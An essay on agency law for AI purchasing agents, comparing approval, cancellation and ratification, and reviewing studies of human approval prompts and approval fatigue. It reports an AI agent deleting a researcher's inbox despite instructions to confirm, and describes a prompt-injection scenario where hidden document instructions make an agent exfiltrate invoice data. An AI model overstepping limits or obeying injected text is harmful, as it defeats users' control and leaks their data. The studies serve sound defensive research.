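Under specific approval, the finance director agrees to the contract before the purchasing agent signs it. The agent then has actual authority, and the contract binds both sides from signature, so no outsider can gain rights between the signature and the company's consent. Until the agent signs, however, the vendor has promised nothing and may take another customer. The approval also covers only the terms the director agreed to. If the vendor adds a five-year renewal before the agent signs, the agent has to ask again.

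In a deal made subject to approval, the agent settles the terms with the vendor, but the document states that nothing binds the company until the finance director approves. The vendor can withdraw until then, even in England. *The Rule in Bolton v. Lambert* describes *Watson v Davies*, a 1931 English case in which a majority of a charity's board accepted a seller's offer of property, subject to ratification at a later board meeting. The court held that the seller could withdraw at any time before the board ratified.

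In *Goodison v. Doyle*, an Ontario case from 1925, a buyer signed a form to purchase a machine. The selling company was "to approve" the form, with or without notice to him, and he cancelled before its head office had done so. The trial judge held him to the purchase, following the English decision against Lambert. The appeal court disagreed. Scratchley had claimed to accept Lambert's offer in his company's name, but nobody had yet claimed to accept for the machine company, so the buyer had made only an offer, which he could withdraw.

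Under English law, oddly, a vendor can withdraw if the agent discloses its spending limit, but may be unable to if the agent wrongly claims full authority. In the United States, the vendor can withdraw in both cases until the company approves.

In the American case *Frank M. Kuzmeskus vs. Pickup Motor Company, Inc* (1953), a buyer met a dealer's general manager and a salesman one evening, ordered four buses and paid a $1,000 deposit. Each order stated that it was "not binding unless authorized by an officer of the company". The buyer telephoned the next morning to cancel. The court ordered the dealer to return the deposit with interest because, even if the general manager had the power to authorize the orders, he had not indicated to the buyer that he was doing so.

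Approving such a deal therefore differs from ratifying one. An American principal can ratify without telling anyone, but in the bus case the dealer had to communicate its acceptance. A company that uses this arrangement should send its approval to the vendor, not just record it in the minutes. If it worries the vendor will back out, it can pay a small sum for a promise to keep the offer open until a certain date.

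With a contractual right to cancel, by contrast, the contract binds both sides at once. The vendor cannot leave for a better customer, but the company may leave on agreed terms, for example by paying $500 before March 10. The vendor agreed to give the company this choice and can charge for it, whereas a third party who deals with an unauthorized agent gives the principal a similar choice for nothing.

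In exchange for this security, the company gives the agent authority to sign, so the contract binds the company unless someone cancels in time. A manager who finds the contract on March 9 can cancel it for $500, but one who finds it on March 20 has missed the cancellation date and can no longer object that the agent lacked authority.

The agent also has to identify the right kind of contract. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* gives the example of an AI agent that books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. Goodwin acknowledges that requiring users to review the merchant's terms before every purchase would be safer but would make the product less attractive. Limiting the agent to refundable bookings would solve much of the problem without an approval prompt.

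Finally, the agent can act without authority and await ratification. The company can then refuse, but that may not recover money the agent has already paid. Under American law, according to Goodwin, a bank that follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can generally treat a payment order as binding on its customer, even if the order was unauthorized. Consumers who give an AI agent their bank credentials are in a similar position. Credit card rules protect consumers better, because cardholders can dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss.

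| Arrangement | Can the vendor leave before the company decides? | Can the company leave? | What happens if the company does nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific approval | Yes | Yes | No contract |
| Deal subject to approval | Yes | Yes | No contract |
| Right to cancel | No | Yes, on the agreed terms until the deadline | The contract continues |
| Act awaiting ratification | In the United States yes, in England usually no | Yes, unless apparent authority binds it | Usually no contract, but silence can amount to consent |

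### How often reviewers catch a bad act

Specific approval protects the company only if the finance director notices which contracts to refuse. The most detailed figures on this come from coding agents, which ask a developer for permission before running a command or changing a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why Anthropic stopped relying on these prompts by default for many customers of its coding agent. An automated classifier now checks each action and blocks those it rates as dangerous.

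Users had approved 97% of the prompts. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. So Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research firm, did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

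The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that a person had approved. People refused only 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

People also did worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because nearly all of them are routine.

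There are good reasons for caution about these numbers. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published them to justify a change to it, and the testers had none of their own code at stake. Coding commands may also arrive dozens of times an hour in technical notation, while a $100,000 contract would stand out among a manager's messages. A finance director would probably catch more than 14% of bad contracts, though nobody seems to have measured this. But an AI agent that sent the director sixty requests a day could cause much the same fatigue.

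Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone further than the company's employees wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as consent. An instruction to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, does not authorize overwriting the code's shared history.

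A lawyer would recognize the mistake of stretching a general instruction to cover an extraordinary act. A classifier for contracts might make it often, because the hard question with contracts is usually what the principal authorized. Anthropic warned that its classifier does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and its August announcement still advised people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

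In an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant buy $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested, and eleven let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

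They stopped about two-thirds of the unwanted purchases, a far higher share than Anthropic's testers managed with dangerous commands. But they made only 18 decisions, all described in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. In a real office, bad requests would be much rarer and easier to miss.

Yan also let 35 people set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the people who reviewed every action, though Yan recruited some of the group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Still, a company whose policy is to "ask" about every unusual act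 has mostly postponed its decisions.

People seem to engage more with plans than with single steps. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Part of the gap may be taste, since a developer can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, while few people have opinions about a routine command. But reviewing a plan also lets the user consider the purpose of the work before the details obscure it.

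Some AI agents, including the coding agent Devin, already ask for approval of a plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Checking at well-chosen points during a task may also work better than checking only at the end. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 81% of 48 participants preferred these intermediate checks, and tasks took 13.54% less time with them.

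A purchasing plan might authorize the agent to find a support vendor for up to $80,000, for one year, with no exclusivity. Approving the plan gives the agent actual authority for any contract within those terms. The limits matter more than they would in a coding plan, because a director who approves only "find us a support vendor" may have authorized much more than intended.

### Explaining before acting

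Desai and Riedl propose that an AI agent explain its understanding of the task before it does anything irreversible. If the agent that chose the $150 courier had done this, the user could have set a price limit first. Desai and Riedl also suggest that the agent clarify the scope of its authority when it receives the instructions, then seek confirmation before carrying out the task.

They recognize that confirming every action may frustrate users, who want an AI agent so that they don't have to supervise each step, but they leave open when an agent should ask. Restricting the explanation to irreversible acts is a good start, since a user can correct a reversible one later. For example, Geoffrey Fowler's card company notified him that Operator had bought eggs, so in Desai and Riedl's view he could still have tried to cancel the order or dispute the charge.

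An explanation also has to contain what the user needs to judge the act. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A prompt reading "Sign service agreement? Yes/No" would have the same defect because it leaves out the terms. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

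*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it helps to give reviewers better information. In one scenario, a user tells an AI agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Malicious instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

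Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
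| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, because the study was small. With better prompts, people also refused slightly more of the legitimate requests. As in Yan's study, harmful requests were far more common than they would be at work. Even so, an extra 17 seconds is a short delay when the decision concerns a $100,000 contract.

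The same trick can defeat a spending limit without any malicious document. Suppose an AI agent signs three $40,000 contracts with one vendor in a month. Each is under the $50,000 limit, but together they total $120,000. A useful approval prompt for the third contract would give that total. The figure should come from the company's records, as Hossain and colleagues do with their record of the agent's actions, because the agent's own account may leave something out.

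The reviewer also needs a way to refuse clearly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible, and that users be able to refuse either a single action or a whole approach. If the director refuses a $100,000 contract because the company does not want outside support, an AI agent that thinks the director only rejected that vendor may propose another an hour later. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

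### When asking is worth the cost

A question is worth asking if the benefit of the answer is likely to outweigh the burden of getting it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to work on the value of information in the 1950s and 1960s. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents by weighing the expected gain from a question against the burden on the user.

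For approvals, the calculation also has to allow for reviewers who miss things. As a rule of thumb, the agent should ask if

*q* × *L* × *c* > *k*

where *q* is the chance that a fully informed principal would refuse the act, *L* is the loss if the act goes ahead anyway, *c* is the share of bad acts that the reviewer catches, and *k* is the cost of asking.

Suppose the director would want to refuse 5% of the agent's over-limit contracts, each of those loses $20,000, and waiting for an answer costs $200. If the director catches every bad contract, asking saves an average of $1,000 per contract (5% × $20,000), so the agent should ask. If the director catches only 14% of them, asking saves $140, which is less than the $200 cost of waiting, so it isn't worth asking.

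| Share of bad contracts caught | Average saving from asking | Worth a $200 delay? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | Yes |
| 76%, as with Hossain's best prompt | $760 | Yes |
| 60%, as in Yan's approval group | $600 | Yes |
| 20% | $200 | Break-even |
| 14%, as in Anthropic's test | $140 | No |
| 5%, as after 50 prompts in that test | $50 | No |

The percentages come from different kinds of decisions, so they show how much the reviewer's attention matters but do not predict how a finance director would perform.

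A poor reviewer is not a reason to let an agent act first and await ratification, because the same inattentive person would then review the contract after the company has something to lose by refusing it. Suppose the agent proposes 100 such contracts, five of them bad. A careful review costs $350 per contract, including the delay, and catches 90% of the bad ones. In the evening review, cancelling a contract costs $1,000 and the reviewer's time is free. A good contract is worth $400 to the company.

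| What the company does | Loss from bad contracts | Cost of the procedure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the agent sign and never checks | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Asks an inattentive reviewer first (14% caught) | $86,000 | $20,000 | $106,000 |
| Lets the agent sign, and the same reviewer checks that evening | $86,700 | $0 | $86,700 |
| Asks a careful reviewer first (90% caught) | $10,000 | $35,000 | $45,000 |
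| Forbids these contracts | $0 | $38,000 | $38,000 |

Ratification saves the company the cost of a nearly useless prompt, but almost all the losses remain. Improving the review or blocking the contracts cuts the total by about half. Blocking is best here only because a good contract is worth so little, and careful review is cheaper once a good contract is worth more than roughly $470. A careful reviewer will also refuse some good contracts. If that happened 14% of the time, as with Hossain's best prompt, it would cost about $5,300 more, and blocking would remain cheaper up to a somewhat higher value per good contract.

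The loss *L* is the smaller of the cost of keeping the contract and the cost of cancelling it, so reversible acts seldom justify asking for approval beforehand, as long as someone reviews them in time to reverse them.

The burden of asking for approval depends on what else the reviewer has to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that share one person's attention, such as a procurement manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. A question from one agent can delay the answer to another, so a rule applied to each agent separately cannot always give good results. In the paper's simulations, a policy that accounted for these delays cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask.

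Under their model, an agent could reduce the cost of asking in two ways. It can first look for the answer in the company's records, where an earlier order may show the longest delivery time the company accepts. It can also ask early and continue with other work while it waits. A purchasing agent that asks about the contract length while still comparing prices might reduce a $200 delay cost to almost nothing. But Wang and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly, which approval fatigue makes doubtful.

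The rule of thumb has two further limits. It counts only the principal's losses, so it would let an agent take risks at the expense of a lender or a vendor's staff. It also relies on averages. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an unwanted $2 million guarantee has an average loss of only $2,000, but a company that would fail if it had to honor the guarantee should not accept that risk. For acts like these, the company should require specific approval and make sure the software cannot act without it.

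### A procedure for the company

The company can turn this into a procedure before its purchasing agent, human or AI, signs anything else.

**1. Extraordinary acts.** The list of extraordinary acts should include contracts above $50,000, loans, guarantees, lawsuit settlements and equipment sales. It should also include contracts with one vendor that together exceed $50,000, and terms that are dangerous whatever the contract's value, such as exclusivity or renewal for several years. Goodwin recommends a pause for unusual merchants, atypical amounts and new payment methods.

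**2. Choose an arrangement for each.** The choice depends on how easily the company can reverse the act and whom it affects.

| Act | Can the company reverse it? | Who else does it affect? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returnable goods or cancellable bookings up to $50,000 | Yes, until a known date | Hardly anyone | Authority to buy with a right to cancel |
| Service contract above $50,000 | At a cost that rises once work starts | The vendor and its staff | Subject to approval, with no work or payment before then |
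| Sale of equipment | Rarely after delivery | Other buyers, customers renting it, lenders | Specific approval |
| Loan | Only by repaying it | The lender | Specific approval |
| Guarantee | Rarely | A lender that may release money at once | Specific approval by the board |
| Settlement of a lawsuit | Rarely, and perhaps only in court | The other side and any insurer | Subject to written approval |

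The company should not plan to rely on later ratification for any of these acts. It should keep ratification for mistakes, such as a contract that an agent signs because it misread its limit. If an offer will expire before anyone can approve it, the agent can ask the vendor for more time or for a right to cancel.

Written instructions are not enough to enforce the table. Yan describes an AI agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and did not stop when she told it to. The company should not give the agent the passwords, signing keys and payment access it would need for a loan or a guarantee. For service contracts, the agent's standard form should state on its face that approval is required, so that the vendor cannot reasonably believe the agent's signature is final.

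**3. Decide who approves, and on what information.** The approver must have the power to do the act personally, so requests for guarantees go to the board. The request should give the terms and facts a principal would need for ratification, especially those that could change the answer. For the $100,000 contract it might read:

"The proposed support contract costs $100,000 for 12 months, which is $50,000 above the purchasing agent's limit. It renews automatically unless we cancel by February 1. Work starts on March 6, after which leaving would cost about $15,000. The next quote was $88,000. The signed draft and both quotes are attached."

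The approval should apply only to that draft, and the software should ask again if any term changes. The company should record what the approver saw and when, and limit the number of requests each person receives. Nobody has established a safe number, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment had become much less careful by the fiftieth prompt.

The company can measure how often its reviewers catch bad contracts. Once or twice a month, it could send the director a fictitious contract with an obvious flaw, such as a five-year exclusivity clause, without ever passing it to a vendor. If the director catches 14 out of 20, the catch rate is about 70%, and each request is worth about $700 under the assumptions above. The company should tell the director that it runs these tests, but not when.

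Each review should have a deadline that falls before the cost of refusing rises or the offer expires, whichever comes first. For the $100,000 contract, a deadline of noon on March 5 would leave time to tell the vendor before work starts the next day. For a cancellable booking, the deadline should be at least a day before the right to cancel ends. If the director is away, the request should pass to a named deputy with the same power so that it does not wait seventeen days.

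The purchase form should state that silence is not approval. It could read: "This order does not bind either party until our finance director approves it in writing. Silence, payment and use of the service are not approval." Staff have to follow this clause, or a court may treat it as waived.

The company's software needs the same rule. If the deadline passes without an answer, it should tell the vendor that the company has not approved the contract. If the purchase comes with a right to cancel, it should cancel, because doing nothing would leave the company bound. If the finance director had been away from March 3 to March 20 with no deputy, the vendor would have received a refusal on March 5, before it moved any of the company's data.
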